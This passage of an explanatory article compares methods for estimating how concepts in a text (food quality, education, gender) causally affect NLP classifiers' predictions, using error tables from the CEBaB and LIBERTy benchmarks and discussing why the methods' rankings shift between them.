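- INLP erases the concept from the model's activations and measures how the output changes.
- CausaLM trains a second model to ignore the concept and compares the two models' outputs.

The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier that predicts one of five star ratings. Lower is better on all three distances.

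| Method | Information about the change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sampling | Direction and all concept labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Direction and all concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Direction | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | None | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | None | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
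| ConceptSHAP | None | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | None | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Four of the six published methods failed to beat matched sampling on any distance, and Abraham and colleagues called matched sampling the best method at capturing both the direction and the size of effects. The S-Learner did about as well. It had the lowest L2 error for all four models in the study (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network). Averaged over the four models and the three distances, both methods score 0.62.

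TCAV and matched sampling both have L2 errors about as high as a method would get by predicting no effect for any review. TCAV's L2 error of 0.82 is almost equal to its norm difference, which happens when predicted effects are close to zero, and matched sampling's error is only slightly lower, at 0.81. Noise from incidental differences between the two reviews seems to cancel out most of what matched sampling gains from using the concept labels.

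The comparison was also uneven because four of the methods did not receive the direction of the change. If a change and its reverse have exactly opposite reference effects, a method that makes the same prediction for both will have cosine distances of 1 − k and 1 + k for some number k. These average 1 whatever the method predicts, and TCAV's average is 1.00. INLP also lacks the direction, but erasing the food from a review should lower the rating if the review praises the food and raise it if the review criticises the food. The original text therefore often determines the direction, which may be why INLP had the lowest cosine distance for BERT.

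The ranking also depended on the task. When BERT classified reviews only as negative or positive, matched sampling had an L2 error of 0.19 and the S-Learner 0.31. But the mean cosine distances were 0.75 and 0.66. In a two-class task, this means that matched sampling got the sign of the effect wrong in about 38% of cases and the S-Learner in about 33%.

Abraham and colleagues did not score the methods on average effects, so we can't tell from their study whether the ranking would differ at that level. Matched sampling might well have done better there, since much of the noise from individual reviews would cancel, although any consistent difference between the sampled reviews and the true counterfactuals would remain. Averaging helps even within a single input. When Gat and colleagues averaged over ten matching reviews for each input instead of using one, the L2 error for BERT fell from 0.81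 to 0.68, below the S-Learner's 0.74.

### Training on counterfactuals and writing new ones

None of the methods in the first study learned from counterfactual texts. Wu and colleagues used such texts to train a causal proxy model, which is a copy of the explained model. The copy learns to predict the explained model's output for the counterfactual text from the original text and information about the change. The input-based version adds a marker to the text to indicate the change. The hidden-state version replaces some of the copy's activations with activations from a review that already has the new concept value.

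Gat and colleagues instead asked a language model to write the counterfactual text, then ran the explained model on it. They tried ChatGPT, with and without examples in the prompt, and T5, a smaller model they trained on CEBaB's human edits. The table compares both approaches with earlier results for BERT.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result for each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
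| Matched sampling, as Gat and colleagues measured it | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Input-based proxy, trained on sampled reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-based proxy, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

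The figures for matched sampling are nearly the same as in the original study, so a rough comparison across the studies is reasonable. Both approaches cut the L2 error by about 40% from the best earlier result. ChatGPT with examples had a mean error of 0.30 over five explained models and all three distances, compared with 0.58 for matched sampling.

The proxy models improved because they were trained to reproduce the model's output for the counterfactual, not simply because they had more data. When Wu and colleagues gave the S-Learner the same human edits, its L2 error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The hidden-state proxy explained its own predictions even better than it explained BERT's, with an L2 error of 0.38. Because it also predicts ratings about as well as BERT, a developer could deploy it in BERT's place.

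Human edits helped every method that could learn from them except the S-Learner. This is partly because the edits are closer to true counterfactuals than sampled reviews are. But the reference effects in CEBaB also come from human edits, and the same crowdworker could contribute to both training and test texts, so some of the gain may come from imitating the editors.

An experiment with GPT-3 also supports this. Wu and colleagues asked it to write counterfactuals after showing it pairs of texts in the prompt. For the LSTM network, GPT-3's L2 error was 0.49 when the pairs were human edits and 0.76, slightly worse than the S-Learner's, when they were separate reviews. The human edits presumably taught GPT-3 how much of a review to leave unchanged. But ChatGPT did well even without examples, so imitating CEBaB's crowdworkers cannot fully explain the good results.

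### How LIBERTy creates its counterfactuals

Toker and colleagues avoid human edits by specifying the entire process that produces each text. They write a causal model of the concepts, sample values from it, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a text. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the others with the same random noise, and have GPT-4o write a text from the new values. This procedure is abduction, action and prediction, but abduction, which means inferring the noise, is trivial here because they recorded the noise when they generated the original.

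In the CV dataset, the equation for work experience is

W = round(0.5 · A + 0.3 · E + ε)

with the result limited to values from 0 to 2. A is the age group, E is education and ε is random noise. Take an applicant aged 33–44 (A = 1) who finished only high school (E = 0), and let ε be −0.1. Then W = round(0.4) = 0, which stands for 2–5 years of experience. Changing education to a master's degree (E = 2) gives W = round(1.0) = 1, or 6–10 years. The counterfactual CV will therefore mention more experience as well as a higher degree. Certificates, volunteering and socioeconomic status also depend on education and may change too.

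GPT-4o also receives a persona and a template, which stay the same in both versions. The persona might be an applicant's motivation for choosing a career. The template sets out the structure of the text and usually comes from a real document. The templates for the disease dataset, for example, come from 1,310 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for a diagnosis.

GPT-4o also generates text at temperature zero to avoid random word choice. Toker and colleagues explain that the second text would otherwise often tell a completely different story. They regard the reference effect as exact, given the causal model and these settings.

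However, an exact reference effect can still include the effects of incidental wording. In one pair of job interviews, the nurse changes from male to female and, as a result, moves from a psychiatric department to intensive care. The second interview also drops the nurse's name, asks two questions in a different order, and omits a remark that the nurse had originally trained for a different licence. Temperature zero makes GPT-4o's output repeatable, but a small change in the prompt can still alter many sentences. If the explained model responds to these incidental differences, the reference effect includes that response, which an auditor interested only in gender and its consequences would regard as edit noise.

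Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check a sample of the texts. They gave the pairs an average score of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly one text was the counterfactual of the other. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts overall but only 84.7% in the CVs, so some concept changes in the CVs may be hard to detect.

### Results on LIBERTy

LIBERTy has three datasets:

- In the workplace violence dataset, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence (1,317 pairs of texts).
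- In the disease dataset, it reads a description of symptoms and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza (932 pairs).
- In the CV dataset, it rates applicants on three levels (998 pairs).

The texts average over 300 words, much longer than a typical restaurant review. Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model for each task, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without task-specific training.

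Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods. Five of them look for existing texts that have the new concept value and average the results over the three best matches. Fine-tuned matching chooses these texts using the embeddings, or internal representations, of a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task. Two others use embeddings from general-purpose models, and the last two compare predicted concept values, as either labels or probabilities. The sixth method has Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the original text. The seventh, LEACE, erases the concept from the explained model's activations, and they used it only for the disease dataset and the three trained models. The eighth, ConceptSHAP, produced only overall importance scores.

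The error in the next table is the mean of the three distances. For order-faithfulness, higher is better.

| Method | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CVs | Mean error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
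| Matching on sentence embeddings | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on general DeBERTa embeddings | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Language-model edits had a larger mean error than every kind of matching, and their order-faithfulness was no better than chance. On CEBaB, by contrast, their error had been about half that of matching on concept labels.

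Without the disease dataset, the edits' mean error would be about 0.50, slightly lower than that of the two methods that use general embeddings. When GPT-4o rated CVs, the edits had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching. But they also had the lowest order-faithfulness, at 0.60.

On the disease dataset, the order-faithfulness of the edits was 0.36 on average and only 0.10 for Llama, far below random guessing. Ties are one possible cause. If two edits leave the model's output unchanged, both predicted effects are zero, so their difference has no sign and cannot match the sign of the reference difference.

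How well fine-tuned matching works also depends on the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, which is the same type of network as the matching model and was trained for the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching on concept labels had an error of 0.53 for GPT-4o, so fine-tuning had only a small advantage there.

More surprisingly, a similar method failed on CEBaB. When Gat and colleagues matched reviews using a model they had trained to predict star ratings, the mean error was 0.66, the same as for random matching. Such a model would presumably match reviews with similar ratings, which would make the predicted effects too small. The results for BERT fit this explanation. The method had a lower L2 error than random matching (0.82 versus 0.96) but a higher norm difference (0.59 versus 0.49). Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful matches,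 but that doesn't explain why such training didn't help on CEBaB. They report only the mean of the three distances, so we can't check whether the predicted effects on LIBERTy were also too small.

LIBERTy also leaves out the simplest baseline, which predicts the average effect for every input, so it is unclear how much any of these methods captures about the differences between inputs.

### Why the ranking changed

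Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit texts much as people do, by changing the wording of the original to fit the new concept value. In LIBERTy, the reference texts come from the causal model, so an edit that looks right to a person may not match them.

The education example shows how this could happen. An editor who changes "high school" to "master's degree" may leave the 2–5 years of experience alone, whereas the reference CV mentions 6–10 years. Toker and colleagues' prompt told Gemini which concepts might change as a result, but not how. Another prompt, which listed all the concepts in the CV, reduced the error on the three trained models slightly, from 0.57 to 0.54. Fine-tuned matching averaged 0.28 on the same models, so switching prompts would not have closed the gap.

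But these knock-on changes probably do not account for most of the gap. Matching on concept labels misses the same part of the effect, because it looks for a CV with a master's degree and the same amount of experience as the original, and it still had a lower error than the edits. Language-model edits did worst on the disease dataset, where there are few knock-on changes to miss because only two of the seven symptoms influence another symptom.

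Another possibility is that LIBERTy's synthetic texts favour matching. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and all the texts that the matching methods could choose from, whereas Gemini wrote the edits. The three trained models had learned from GPT-4o's writing and may have responded differently to Gemini's. Personas and templates are also drawn at random, independently of the concepts, so two CVs with the same concept values differ only by chance in everything else, as matching requires. In real restaurant reviews, hidden confounders may cause systematic differences between texts with the same concept values.

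Gat and colleagues' second benchmark, a set of tweets about five subjects such as feminism and climate change, partly tests this objection. GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to suggest a writer of a particular age, gender or job, then edited the test tweets again to create the reference counterfactuals. Although most of the texts were synthetic, ChatGPT's edits had a mean error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Synthetic text alone therefore does not make matching the more accurate method. However, the test put matching at a disadvantage, because the available matches were always about a different subject from the original tweet.

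In both benchmarks where language-model edits won, the reference texts were also edits, made by people in one and by GPT-4 in the other. In the benchmark where they lost, GPT-4o had written the reference texts from scratch. This only weakly supports Toker and colleagues' explanation, because the benchmarks also differ in text length, task and the language model that made the edits. Human edits also aren't always light. In CEBaB, many changed about a quarter of the characters, but another large group changed about three quarters.

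A cleaner test would keep LIBERTy's original texts and create two reference texts for each, one by editing and one by regenerating. If language-model edits beat matching when scored against the edited references but lost to it against the regenerated ones, the type of reference would explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old, and a newer model might predict the knock-on changes better.

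### Sensitivity and importance

Opposite effects can cancel in LIBERTy's importance scores but not in its sensitivity scores, which add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities before averaging over inputs. Cancellation seems to have made little difference to which concepts ranked highest. Toker and colleagues list the three most important concepts for three combinations of dataset and model, and ranking by sensitivity gives the same three in the same order each time. For GPT-4o on CVs, they are work experience (sensitivity 0.73), education (0.68) and race (0.42). Cancellation could still have changed the order of the less important concepts.

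Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to concept changes than the trained models, particularly for demographic concepts. They attribute this to developers' efforts to reduce bias after initial training. GPT-4o's scores for CVs fit that explanation, since its sensitivity to gender is 0.21 and DeBERTa's is 0.43. But in the violence dataset, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race is 0.72, the highest of the five models.

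Llama's scores in that dataset are low for all seven concepts (0.21 to 0.23), including non-demographic ones such as department and seniority. Since the regenerated texts differ in incidental wording, even a concept that Llama ignored would get a positive score. Similar scores for such different concepts may therefore reflect mostly noise.

### Single inputs and average effects

Toker and colleagues also tested whether the methods rank whole concepts in the order of their importance scores. The table compares these results with those for single inputs, and its last two columns show one case where the two disagree.

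| Method | Single inputs, overall | Average effects, overall | Single inputs, GPT-4o on violence | Average effects, GPT-4o on violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Matching on sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
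| Matching on general DeBERTa embeddings | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Language-model edits | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The six methods rank in the same order overall on single inputs as on average effects, apart from a tie for second place on single inputs. ConceptSHAP, which has no scores for single inputs, had a mean score of only 0.41 on average effects.

For GPT-4o on the violence dataset, however, language-model edits ranked last on single inputs and tied for first on average effects. The edits may have contained errors that varied from text to text and largely cancelled in the averages. Fine-tuned matching showed the opposite pattern when GPT-4o rated CVs, with the highest order-faithfulness on single inputs (0.65) but the lowest on average effects (0.64).

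Such reversals could easily be due to chance. With seven concepts there are only 21 pairs to rank, so a score of 0.95 means 20 correct pairs, and one more mistake would lower it to 0.90. The two tests also require different rankings, one of changes to a single text and the other of whole concepts. The test on average effects checks only their order, not their size.

On the evidence so far, the choice of reference counterfactual has affected the methods' rankings more than the choice between single inputs and averages. Language-model edits were the best of these methods on CEBaB but one of the worst on LIBERTy, and fine-tuned matching did nearly the opposite. Within LIBERTy, the methods ranked in almost the same order on single inputs and on averages. But the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides their reference counterfactuals, and the comparison within LIBERTy covers only rankings.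 The methods' errors have not yet been compared on either benchmark between single inputs and the corresponding average effects.
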